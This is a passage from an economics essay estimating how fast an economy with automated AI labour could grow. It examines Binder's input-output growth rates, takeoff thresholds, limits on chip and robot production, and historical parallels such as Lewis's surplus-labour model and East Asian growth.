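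A fast takeoff requires much less than this. Output only has to double, which is possible even if people still do half the work. If growth starts slowly, output also takes longer to reach the limit. At 15% a year, it takes 20 years to grow twentyfold, compared with a little over four years if it doubles annually, as Binder thinks it could in a fully automated economy. Faster growth therefore leaves less time to automate the last tasks before they begin to limit output.

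The argument is based on the number of tasks AI can't do, but the limit on output depends on how much labour those tasks take. If the last 5% of tasks took up 20% of today's working time, output could grow only fivefold. Jones and Tonetti's assumptions favour Binder here. They argue that machines tend to start with the tasks that use the most human labour, because work that people find hard is often easy for machines. The last tasks would then use less labour than average.

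Retraining is a more serious difficulty. For output to grow twentyfold, 19 out of 20 workers would have to change jobs and become as good at the last task as the people already doing it. Binder offers no evidence that they could. If the last task were rewiring old buildings and only a quarter of those workers could learn it, output could reach at most 5.8 times today's level. But the economy would not need all of them at once. If output grew 15% a year, the number of people doing the last task would have to double about every 4.6 years, which leaves time to train many of them. If output doubled every year, the number of electricians would have to double every year too, leaving less time for training.

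People could be left with far more than one task in 20 if AI can't do physical work. If cognitive and physical work each made up half of human labour, and AI did all of the cognitive work but none of the physical work, output could at most double, and only if office workers moved to building sites, farms and hospitals. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through the night, for at least several decades.

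Binder doubts that the gap between cognitive and physical work would last. An AI that can do every remote job has to handle real-time control and spatial reasoning, so Binder thinks it could also operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can already do skilled work under competent control. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour around the clock. A robot that replaced only one person's 40-hour week would take about 25 weeks, which is still very quick. Both calculations assume that the robot works as well as the person, and a robot that can lift a patient safely may be much harder to build than one that can fold laundry.

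Binder also thinks that slow adoption of AI would at worst postpone rapid growth by a few years. That may be true of long-run growth, but the takeoff can change from fast to slow if firms take more than four years to automate their work instead of two.

Some tasks will stay human because people want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even after AI became able to do everything. Binder gives the examples of babysitting and singing. He accepts that such services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but argues that this doesn't stop factories from making more factories.

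Whether work that only people can do limits total output depends on what people want as they get richer. If they insisted on 20 times as many concerts to go with 20 times as many goods, musicians would be a bottleneck, and better AI could not remove it because a machine's performance would not count. If they were content with the same number of concerts, musicians would be doing supplementary work. The min function fits only the first case. People probably want somewhat more concerts as they get richer, but they don't need 20 times as many judges to use 20 times as many machines.

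## How fast could capital reproduce itself?

If the country in the earlier sections had free AI labour and reinvested everything it produced, it would grow 28% a year. That calculation treats all output as a single good, but much of what a real economy owns, such as houses and shops, isn't used to make machines. A country that built only what machine-making requires could therefore grow faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of forum posts, uses data on what each American industry needs to produce its goods to estimate how much faster.

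### The min model with hundreds of inputs

The data come from input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. For example, one entry gives the dollars of electricity that go into a dollar of aluminium. Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

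With fixed proportions, each industry's output is

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, K₁/b₁, K₂/b₂, …)

Each x is a good that the industry uses up during the year, such as steel or electricity, and a is the amount it uses per dollar of output. Each K is a kind of equipment or building that the industry owns, and b is the amount it needs per dollar of yearly output, like v in the simple model. The formula has no term for labour because AI does all the work.

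Industries also limit each other. Making more aluminium takes more electricity, which takes more turbines, which take more steel. If consumers get nothing, all the output that industries don't use up in production goes into replacing worn-out capital and building more. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all the industries can then expand together.

### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy makes only machines and buildings. To make $1 of machines a year, it needs $1 of machines and $1 of factory buildings. To put up $1 of buildings a year, it needs $2 of machines, and the work happens outdoors. Let M be the yearly output of machines, B the yearly output of buildings, and G the growth rate plus depreciation. Each industry has to supply enough for growth and wear, so

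M = G × (M + 2B)

B = G × M

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 = G + 2G², so G is one half. With 5% depreciation, the economy grows 45% a year.

For example, an economy with $200 million of machines and $100 million of buildings can make $100 million of machines and $50 million of buildings a year, while $10 million of machines and $5 million of buildings wear out. The stock of machines therefore grows by $90 million and the stock of buildings by $45 million, or 45% each.

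The economy grows this fast only with twice as many machines as buildings. If it started with $50 million of buildings, it could make only $50 million of machines a year, and its stock of machines would grow 20% at first. The spare machines could go into construction, where they would raise the stock of buildings at a rate of 145% a year. About three quarters of the shortfall in the ratio would be gone after a year. (This assumes that machines can switch industries freely.)

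Suppose people in this economy also own $450 million of houses, which provide $100 million of housing a year. Total capital is $750 million and total output is $250 million, so v is 3, as in the country from the earlier sections. The one-sector formula gives a limit of 28%. The true limit is still 45%, because making machines doesn't require houses. To reach it, the economy only has to stop building houses.

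### Growth rates from American data

Binder used the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 398 industries in the form the posts use. He combined them with government figures on each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast these wear out. He also added public roads, water systems and power utilities. The calculation assumes full automation but no other new technology. It also assumes no foreign trade, so everything has to be made with American methods.

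"Full automation" here mainly means automating factories, building sites, mines and power stations. Binder points out that this growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers, because an economy devoted to making machines doesn't need their services.

The table gives continuous growth rates in physical output; GDP may grow at a different rate. Each row adds another cost to the row above it. "Full shifts" means that no machine is idle during a plant's existing working hours. "Emergency" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. "Always running" means that plants run every hour of every week.

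| | Current use | Full shifts | Emergency | Always running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Paying for robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and replacing fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Waiting for new capital to start work | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If labour were free and plants ran as much as they do now, output would double in 1.1 years. Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants somewhere between the emergency level and continuous operation.

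These rates are well above 28% for the same reason as in the two-sector example. With 5% depreciation, the one-sector formula gives 61% growth only if v is about 1.5, half the value in the earlier sections. Housing and most capital in services are excluded because they don't help produce more capital. Machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%.

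Results for other rich countries are similar. Using a coarser set of tables, Binder found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 in the US by the same method. Britain and Ireland were left out because of problems with their data. The series describes its results as in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Rose Hadshar from 2025 and Hanson's 2001 model. However, Hanson's 40% growth is noticeably slower.

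The study has had less scrutiny than most of the economics in the earlier sections. Binder trained as a physicist and works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness at Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*. Binder wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and describes them as less polished than the main text. They contain the equations and most of the data choices, so errors there would affect the main results. In May 2026 Binder changed the assumptions about robots and computers, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

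### What each cost does to growth

The model assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four people, and that $425,000 of computing equipment and buildings can do the mental work of about 130 people. This puts the AI labour cost (c) at about 0.1 at most, which lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.85 to 0.79.

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and output takes 1.5 years to double instead of 0.88. In the later essay, Binder writes that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The formula 1/(v + c) − δ shows why. An economy that grows 85% a year with free labour has a v of about 1.1, so a c of 1 nearly doubles the capital it needs. The same c would matter much less if v were 3.

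The next row of the table doubles the capital that mining, oil and gas need, to allow for poorer deposits and the replacement of fossil fuels. Doubling it is probably not enough for an economy that gives up fossil fuels entirely. In a separate calculation with the same labour costs, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the growth rate at 0.45 if all electricity comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and at 0.50 if it comes from nuclear power. Both figures use projected costs for 2030 and leave out building delays.

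Delays matter much more at these speeds than they do today. Suppose capital could grow at a rate r if new machines started work at once, but each one takes τ years to start. The machines starting work today come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). Growth therefore satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

At today's growth rate of 3%, a half-year delay reduces growth by less than 0.05 percentage points. If r is 0.8, the same delay reduces g to 0.59.

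Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A builder pays for a factory gradually, so a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) report that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, and sometimes six to nine, but two years or more in most Western countries. If construction took two years, the average delay for buildings would be about a year, and the growth rate without the mining costs would fall from about 0.66 to 0.59. Robots working day and night could build faster, but people have to build the first robot factories without them.

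Consumption has the largest effect in the table. The rates in the last row fit the Ramsey rule with an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10% a year, which implies much more impatience than the 2% used earlier. With the earlier values, the emergency rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.42 instead of 0.32. Binder thinks competition between companies and countries would keep reinvestment high, because whoever consumed less would soon own much more. This argument may apply better to rival governments than to voters who have just lost their wages.

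### The first doubling

The rates so far apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machine-makers. Today's economy would first have to change its mix of industries. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a share i of today's output, Y₀, into a separate automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g, so its capital k follows

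k′ = gk + iY₀

Starting from nothing, after t years it has

k = (iY₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output has doubled when the sector's output, k/v, equals Y₀. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/i)

About 13% of American output currently goes into physical capital. With that much investment, a g of 0.6 and a v of 3, doubling takes about 4.5 years. With investment of only 0.1% of output, it takes about 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, because most of the sector's capital comes from its own growth.

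These values of g and v are not very consistent with each other. To grow at a rate of 0.6 with 5% depreciation, the sector has to produce 65 cents a year per dollar of capital, so its own v is about 1.5. Using that value shortens the two times to 3.5 and 11.4 years.

A more detailed model starts with 71 industries at their present sizes. A planner decides how much each one produces and where to invest, while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the US makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Among the industries that matter most for growth, electricity, gas and water utilities take longest to double, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses their output as a rough measure of the size of the economy, since every industry needs energy.

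| | Eventual growth rate | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple | Years until they grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Labour costs, current use | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Labour costs, emergency use | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Delays and consumption lengthen these times. If plants run at the emergency level, the country saves half its output, and all new capital takes half a year to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years. With 30% saving and a one-year delay, the first doubling alone takes 6.7 years.

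Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because at that rate the planner is short of factories that make machines, like the country in the earlier sections. Converting existing capital saves a few months at most, even under generous assumptions about how much of it the planner could reuse, because people need most of that capital and houses are of little use for building factories.

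The planner also has powers that nobody in a market economy has. Investors might wait until the first automated factories made money, and governments might refuse to permit such factories. In a comment on Moorhouse (2026), a post sharing the interview with Binder, one reader accepts that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks we can learn very little from it about how likely one is. Binder is more confident, arguing that if one country banned automated production, another would profit by allowing it.

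### Which of these runs are fast takeoffs?

Output that grows at a continuous rate above 0.693 a year doubles within a year, and about half the rates in the table of costs are higher than that. Most of those higher rates still don't produce a fast takeoff, because the automated sector starts small and adds to today's output, just as AI labour added to human labour. The tripling threshold therefore applies again, and for a fast takeoff the sector has to multiply by about 2.97 a year, a continuous rate of 1.09.

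At a rate of 0.79, for instance, the sector grows 2.2-fold a year. When total output first doubles within a year, it is more than five times its original level, so it has doubled over a full four years long before then.

Only three rates in the table are above 1.09 (1.38, 1.26 and 1.20), and all three assume that every plant runs all the time and that new capital starts work as soon as it is made. Adding the delays lowers the rate to 0.95 and makes the takeoff slow.

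None of the runs in the 71-industry model passes either, if the output of utilities is used as a proxy for world output. At current use, output never doubles within a year. At emergency use it barely does, and only after growing about eightfold in five years. That run would probably count as fast on the test that compares an eight-year doubling with a two-year one, because output goes from ordinary growth to quadrupling in under four years.

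### Whether chip production could keep up

A reader of the first post suggested that producing advanced computer chips might be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year. The reader argued that even very large spending might not expand such a complicated industry quickly, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings.

Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs, even if they are much more expensive than expected. If chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can build more of them at once. Binder conceded that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry in the data, and had not investigated it in detail. Binder assumed that AI needs roughly as much computing as the human brain, but agreed that growth could slow considerably, though probably not for long, if AI needed a thousand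 times as much.

Input-output tables generally have this weakness because they treat an industry as if it could always double its output by doubling its inputs. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives two reasons why this may not hold for chips. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that cost about $300 million each, and only one company, ASML, makes them. Manufacturers also have to learn how to make each new chip reliably. Thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real production and study the defects, however good their software is.

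These difficulties apply most strongly to new kinds of chips. Binder's model only requires more of the existing kinds, which manufacturers already know how to make. But a new factory still needs lithography machines and time to match the quality of an old one. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chips might be much easier to expand, which would help if less efficient computers were good enough.

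Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt estimated in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* how far the chip industry could expand by 2034. They considered a large expansion plausible, but found that a shortage of skilled people would probably keep the world's cumulative computing capacity below 10³⁶ operations. This limit would matter less if AI could do those people's jobs. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10³⁶ operations would be enough for about 30 trillion years of one person's thinking, or thousands of years of work for everyone alive. The limit would therefore not hold back an automated economy in its first few years, though manufacturers may make fewer chips than it allows.

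Energy sets another limit on how quickly equipment can reproduce itself. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. A contributor to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* calculates that an economy powered only by solar panels therefore couldn't grow more than 100% a year unless it used less electricity per dollar of output. That limit is far above the threshold for explosive growth, but not above the threshold for a fast takeoff.

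### How many robots could factories make?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

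The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world production of the scarcest types is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow quickly. They think producers could make 10 to 30 times as many reducers if demand surged.

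They also found that American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, while output of synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year. Output of a single product can therefore grow faster than the tripling threshold for a while when a government takes workers and factories from other industries, but a whole economy has no other industries to take them from.

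In Binder's 71-industry model with plants running at the emergency level, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. This roughly fits Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the early years, since a world making 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years could have about 20 million in total by around year four. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and leave out robots building robots, while Binder assumes that robots do all the work from the first day. But if Binder's numbers are about right, the supply of robots would not limit growth, since the robot industry would make up only about 1.4% of the output of an economy growing at its maximum rate.

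### Production without people

The calculations so far assume that industries still use their 2017 production methods, which companies chose when they had to hire people. Part 3 of the series lets industries choose other methods that already exist or that Americans have used before. Its central estimate of the von Neumann rate is between 1 and 2 a year, so output would double every four to eight months.

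Binder is most confident in the change that removes things only human workers need, such as offices and payroll departments. With plants at the emergency level and short building delays, this raises the growth rate to 0.88. Three further changes raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41: every plant adopts better management, industries build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and they use more AI labour in place of machines. The last change relaxes the tables' fixed proportions and uses plant-level estimates of σ, including those of Oberfield and Raval.

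Cheaper equipment makes sense when the economy doubles every year. A machine that lasts 30 years would be a tiny part of the economy for almost all its life, so it is better to build three cheap ones now. It is unclear how far companies could take this. One version of the calculation uses limits for each kind of equipment that are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

Older American methods would also help capital reproduce faster. Binder finds that the von Neumann rate for the US has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines. A steel mill of that time needed more people but less capital per ton of steel, which would be worthwhile if labour were almost free. The rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 when industries that make comparable goods can choose the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and also drop what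 only people need, adopt better management and build cheaper equipment. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare with at least some of the older data, and the comparison is less reliable for products that have changed a lot.

Delays also reduce growth more when methods are faster. With a half-year delay, raising r from 1 to 2 raises growth only from 0.70 to 1.13, and each further increase adds less.

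Most of Part 3's range for the von Neumann rate is above the 1.09 needed for a fast takeoff, if the automated sector uses the new methods from the start and reinvests everything. With the consumption assumed in the last row of the table of costs, the rate would have to be above about 1.7. Binder's range includes rates that high, but only if the older methods and the less certain changes all work together.

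## What happened in economies where labour was plentiful and capital scarce?

Binder calculates growth rates for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Real economies have sustained growth of at most about 10% a year for decades, and the best-known cases are in East Asia after 1960. Those countries had many workers and few machines, much like the min model's capital-limited state.

### Lewis's model of surplus labour

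W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) explains how an economy with plentiful labour and scarce capital grows. It divides the economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector uses machines and buildings and hires workers for profit. The subsistence sector consists of family farms, street traders, porters and servants, and has so many people that a large number could leave without reducing its output. Factories can therefore hire as many workers as they have machines for without raising wages. The wage has to be higher than what people earn in the subsistence sector, usually by 30% or more, to get them to move.

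Owners reinvest part of their profits in more machines and hire more people at the same wage to run them. Because workers are available for every new machine, the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates.

Two of Lewis's examples show how this compares with the growth formula, s/v. In one, a country has to invest 3% of its income to employ 1% more people, so net investment of 12% can equip a workforce that grows 4% a year. This growth rate equals s/v with a v of 3, if s excludes spending to replace worn-out machines and output per worker stays the same. In the other, an owner earns £20 a year on £100 of capital and saves half. If every owner did this, the capitalist sector would grow 10% a year.

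Lewis thought the central problem of development was explaining how a country goes from saving 4% or 5% of its income to saving 12% to 15%. He doubted that people become thriftier. In his model, saving rises because nearly all of it comes from profits, which grow faster than other income. If we combine his two examples, £100 of capital produces about £33 a year, of which workers receive £13 and owners save £10. The capitalist sector therefore saves 30% of its output and grows 10% a year. If it starts with 15% of national income, and the subsistence sector neither saves nor grows, the country saves 4.5% of its income and grows 1.5% a year. With no change in saving habits, the capitalist sector produces 45% of national income about 15 years later, and the country saves 13.5% and grows 4.5% a year.

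This supports the earlier point that AI could raise saving by moving income from workers to owners. But Lewis stressed that saving depends on which owners get the income. In poor countries, landlords received a large share of income and spent much of it on consumption, while industrialists built more factories. If the gains from AI went mainly to owners of scarce land, saving might rise much less.

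The process ends when the surplus workers run out. If the capitalist sector starts with a tenth of the workforce and grows 10% a year while the workforce grows 1%, it employs everybody after about 26 years. Labour then limits output and wages rise.

Wages can also rise and stop growth before the surplus of workers runs out, and Lewis gives four ways this could happen. Those who stay on the farms have more to eat because fewer people share the harvest. Factory towns need more food, which may raise its price. Farmers may learn better methods and earn more, so factories have to pay more to attract them. Factory workers may also come to expect a higher standard of living.

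### How AI workers would differ from Lewis's workers

Lewis's workers must be paid enough to live on, which leaves owners less to reinvest. If the labour in his example were free, the owner of £100 of capital would receive the full £33, and saving half would make capital grow 16.7% a year instead of 10%. If owners saved all their profit, capital would grow 20% a year with wages and 33% without them. AI workers have costs too, but factories can build more of them, so their supply need not run out after 26 years as the supply of labour does in Lewis's example.

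Three of Lewis's four reasons for an early stop depend on what people can earn elsewhere or expect to earn, so they wouldn't apply to AI. The fourth is the price of food, which factories in his model depend on but can't produce. An automated economy could have the same problem with land or minerals.

Lewis pointed out that people can build roads, irrigation channels and even railway tunnels with only simple tools, and that construction of this kind made up 50% or 60% of investment in industrial countries. Surplus workers could therefore create some capital while using almost none, which the min model doesn't allow. AI systems lack this advantage because they can't do physical work until someone builds robots for them to control.

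### Growth in East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had the combination Lewis described. Large numbers of people moved into paid work, and investment rose in all of them except Hong Kong. Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, measured how much of their growth came from more capital and labour. The table gives Young's continuous growth rates in percent a year, which exclude agriculture for South Korea and Taiwan.

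| | Investment as a share of GDP | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | roughly constant | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 11% in 1960, 47% in 1984 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 20% in the mid-1960s, nearly 40% in 1991 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 10% in the early 1950s, 27% in 1975, then about 20% | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

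Young calculates productivity growth by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income and subtracting the total from output growth. In Singapore, capital received 53% of income and labour 47%, so input growth accounts for 0.53 × 11.5 + 0.47 × 5.7, or 8.8 percentage points a year. Output grew slightly less than that, so productivity fell by 0.3% a year.

Much of the extra labour came from the sources Lewis had listed. The share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27% to 51%, partly because more women took jobs and families had fewer children. In South Korea, employment outside agriculture grew almost twice as fast as total employment. Better education added roughly another percentage point a year to labour growth in each economy. In the published version, *The tyranny of numbers* (1995), Young again argues that the accumulation of inputs played a fundamental role.

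*Economic Growth in East Asia*, a table of estimates by Kim and Lau, attributes 23% of Singapore's growth to technical progress, while Young's estimate is slightly below zero. For South Korea and Taiwan, Kim and Lau's figures are 14% and 15%, compared with Young's figures of about 15% and 25%. In both sets of estimates, inputs account for most of the growth in all four economies. By contrast, Kim and Lau attribute about half of US growth between 1948 and 1990 to technical progress.

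This kind of accounting can't establish what caused the growth. If better technology made factories more profitable and owners therefore built more of them, Young's method would attribute the growth from those extra factories to capital. The data also have weaknesses. Taiwan's statisticians assumed that civil servants became more productive every year, and without that assumption the country's productivity growth falls from 2.4% to 1.9%.

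### Testing the growth formula

If capital alone had limited output, output would have grown as fast as capital and v would have stayed the same. Hong Kong came fairly close to this. In the other three economies, the total value of capital grew between 2.2 and 2.5 points a year faster than output, so v rose by 70% to 80% in 24 years. (These figures use Young's simple totals for capital. The capital column in the table gives more weight to types of capital that earn more.)

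Singapore is the clearest case. In the 1980s it invested around 40% of its output, and its capital stock grew 9.1% a year. Assuming 5% of capital wore out each year, v was about 2.8. If v had been constant, output would also have grown 9.1% a year, but it grew only 6.8%. Output had grown faster in the late 1960s, at 12.5% a year, when Singapore invested a smaller share of it. The min model with a constant v predicts that growth should rise with investment.

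Singapore's v most likely rose because the country was using up its spare workers. Each new machine had fewer people available to run it than the one before, so it added less output. We would expect this if capital can partly replace labour, and it fits Lewis's account of how the process ends. Some of the rise probably had other causes, such as a growing share of investment going to housing and public works.

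### Why growth stayed near 10%

Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculated that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for someone outside Asia. Growth was even faster over some shorter periods, such as 1966 to 1970, when South Korea's output outside agriculture grew 14.4% a year. But none of the four economies kept total growth much above 9% for a whole generation.

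Saving was one limit on growth. With a capital-output ratio (v) of 2.8 and 5% depreciation, Singapore needed to invest about 71% of its output to grow 20% a year. It invested more than almost any other country and still reached only 47% in its peak year. People had to live on the rest, and workers received about half the country's income.

The supply of workers was another limit on growth. A country can raise the share of its population in work from 27% to 51% only once. It also can't repeat the gain in schooling once most of its workers have been to secondary school.

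With AI labour, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. If AI labour had kept Singapore's v at its 1970 level (about 1.75, working backwards from Young's figures), the country would have grown about 18% a year in the 1980s by investing 40% of its output, instead of 6.8%. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a shortage of workers caused the whole rise in v. Still, it suggests that the East Asian record is a poor guide to how fast an economy with AI labour could grow.

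Even so, 18% annual growth is just fast enough to double output in four years, and far too slow to double it in one. If Singapore had reinvested everything, it would have grown about 52% a year, which is still too slow for a one-year doubling. AI labour would not have reduced how much equipment each factory needed or how fast it wore out.

These countries could also buy machines from richer countries and copy methods that already worked. A world economy with plentiful AI labour would have no richer economy to buy from or copy, so it would have to build all its own machines, though AI might design better ones.

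### Recovery after the Second World War

War can make capital scarce much faster than population growth can, because bombing destroys factories while most of their workers survive. Suppose the country from the earlier sections loses half its machines and keeps saving 24%. In the min model, its output falls by half and then grows 3% a year, as it did before the war. If the workforce also grows 3% a year, half of it stays unemployed unless the country saves more.

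Recovery is faster when labour can partly substitute for capital. With a σ of 0.5 between capital and labour and a capital share of 40%, losing half the capital reduces output by only 29%, because each remaining machine is used by more workers. The capital-output ratio, v, therefore falls from 3 to 2.1. With the same saving rate, capital then grows 6.4% a year and output about 5%, and both growth rates fall as the country catches up.

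Williams and Gilchrist (2001) modelled the post-war growth of Germany and Japan in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*. Their model, like the earlier calculation, combines rigid old machines with flexible new ones. In the model, as in the two recoveries, investment and employment rose, productivity growth was high but gradually declined, and the capital-output ratio first fell and then rose.

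It also reproduces the moderate returns to capital seen in Germany and Japan, which are evidence against the strict min model. In that model, plentiful labour pushes wages towards zero and gives owners of capital a very high return, 28% in the earlier example. The lower returns suggest that capital was never the only scarce input in these countries, or that workers could refuse very low wages, as they can in Lewis's model. Rebuilding may therefore have been rapid partly because labour could replace some of the missing machines.

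### When land stopped limiting output

The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel to the arrival of AI, because a new technology relieved a shortage of one input, land, which supplied food, animal feed and firewood. In the min model, land would be a third input alongside capital and labour. If technology reduces the land needed for each unit of output, output can grow until capital or labour becomes the limit.

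Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 and found no growth before 1600. They estimate that productivity then grew 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade (about 0.5% a year) between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, and less to faster productivity growth.

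Suppose capital and population both grow 1.5% a year, the amount of land is fixed, and land receives 30% of income. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, output grows 70% × 1.5%, or 1.05% a year, so output per person falls. If land's share drops to 10%, output grows 1.35% a year, almost a third faster, even though capital, population and productivity grow no faster.

The main evidence comes from rents. According to the forum post *Explosive growth from substitution*, population and capital grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land much scarcer and rents much higher, but rents in Bouscasse and colleagues' data stayed almost flat. The post gives coal and steam power as the obvious reason, since a coal mine can replace the firewood and animal feed from a large area of land. It also claims that replacing land would have been enough on its own to produce the growth explosion, which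 goes further than saying it explains much of the increase.

The post includes wages among the things that grew quickly after 1750, but Bouscasse and colleagues describe real wages in the 18th and early 19th centuries as stagnant and attribute this to rapid population growth. Plentiful labour held wages down even as output grew, as Lewis's model predicts.

The change was also slow. The post calls British growth "explosive", but it was far below 30% a year. Once land no longer limited output, output could grow only as fast as capital and labour, which were both growing slowly. AI could likewise relieve the shortage of labour and still leave growth dependent on how fast people build machines.

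### Which input is scarce now

Flat rents showed that land had become less important. The comparable sign for AI would be a fall in workers' share of income, but *Explosive growth from substitution* reports that this share has not declined much so far in the 2020s. By this measure, labour still limits most of the economy. The post also notes that labour has many more uses than farmland did, so labour may be harder to replace.

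A shortage of memory chips, electricity or data centres would not contradict this. It would limit the supply of AI labour, but the rest of the economy could still have spare machines. Suppose the computing industry owns 2% of the example country's capital, or $6 billion, and wants to double in a year. It needs another $6 billion of equipment, a quarter of the country's annual investment. Chip makers and power companies may be unable to supply that much so quickly, and prices will rise. Meanwhile, building firms may have idle excavators because they can't find drivers.

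High prices for AI chips may even be evidence that labour is scarce. Companies buy the chips largely to do work they would otherwise pay people to do. If capital limited output across the whole economy, more labour of any kind would add nothing, and companies would have little reason to buy hardware that supplies it. The price of ordinary machines would be more informative. If capital had become the scarce input everywhere, owners of excavators, lorries and factories would be earning much higher returns, and wages would be falling in jobs that AI can do.

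Heavy investment in data centres is also weak evidence of how fast an automated economy could grow, because growth depends on the capital-output ratio of the whole system, including the factories, mines and power stations needed to build more of it. In August 2026, Latham-Proença had no credible estimate of how much a dollar of such capital would produce. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes a more modest measurement, labour's share of the cost of AI services today, from chip design and data-centre construction to electricity generation, though its author knows of no serious attempt to estimate it. If that share were already low and falling, AI could expand with few additional workers. If it were high, a shortage of workers such as electricians and chip engineers could slow the supply of AI labour before capital became scarce in the rest of the economy.

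## Can better technology or scarce resources change the outcome?

Once labour is plentiful, the min model gives a constant growth rate of s/v − δ, assuming that machines never improve and no input other than capital and labour runs short. Better machines would lower v and could speed up growth year after year, while a shortage of land or energy could nearly stop growth.

### Growth when machines keep improving

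Suppose research raises the output of each dollar of capital, 1/v, by a steady percentage every year. Output is the capital stock multiplied by 1/v, so

growth of output = growth of 1/v + s/v − δ

The table shows growth for the example country with a saving rate of 60%, 5% depreciation and a v that starts at 3.

| Years from now | v stays at 3 | 1/v rises 2% a year | 1/v rises 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
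| 0 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 15% | 19% | 38% |
| 10 | 15% | 21% | 59% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% | 153% |

If v is constant, output grows exponentially, so it always takes the same time to double. In the other two columns, each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

A takeoff can be slow even if growth keeps accelerating. In the last column, the first one-year doubling of output comes after about 11 years, but by then output has risen ninefold over the previous four years. Saving matters as much as before. If the country saved 24% and 1/v rose 2% a year, growth would start at 5%, reach 9% after 20 years, and take about 110 years to become fast enough to double output in one year.

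Once labour is plentiful, technology raises output only if it lowers v, the amount of capital needed per unit of output. Trammell and Korinek put past technological progress in rich countries at about 2% a year, but that progress made workers more productive, which adds nothing to output when capital is the scarcer input.

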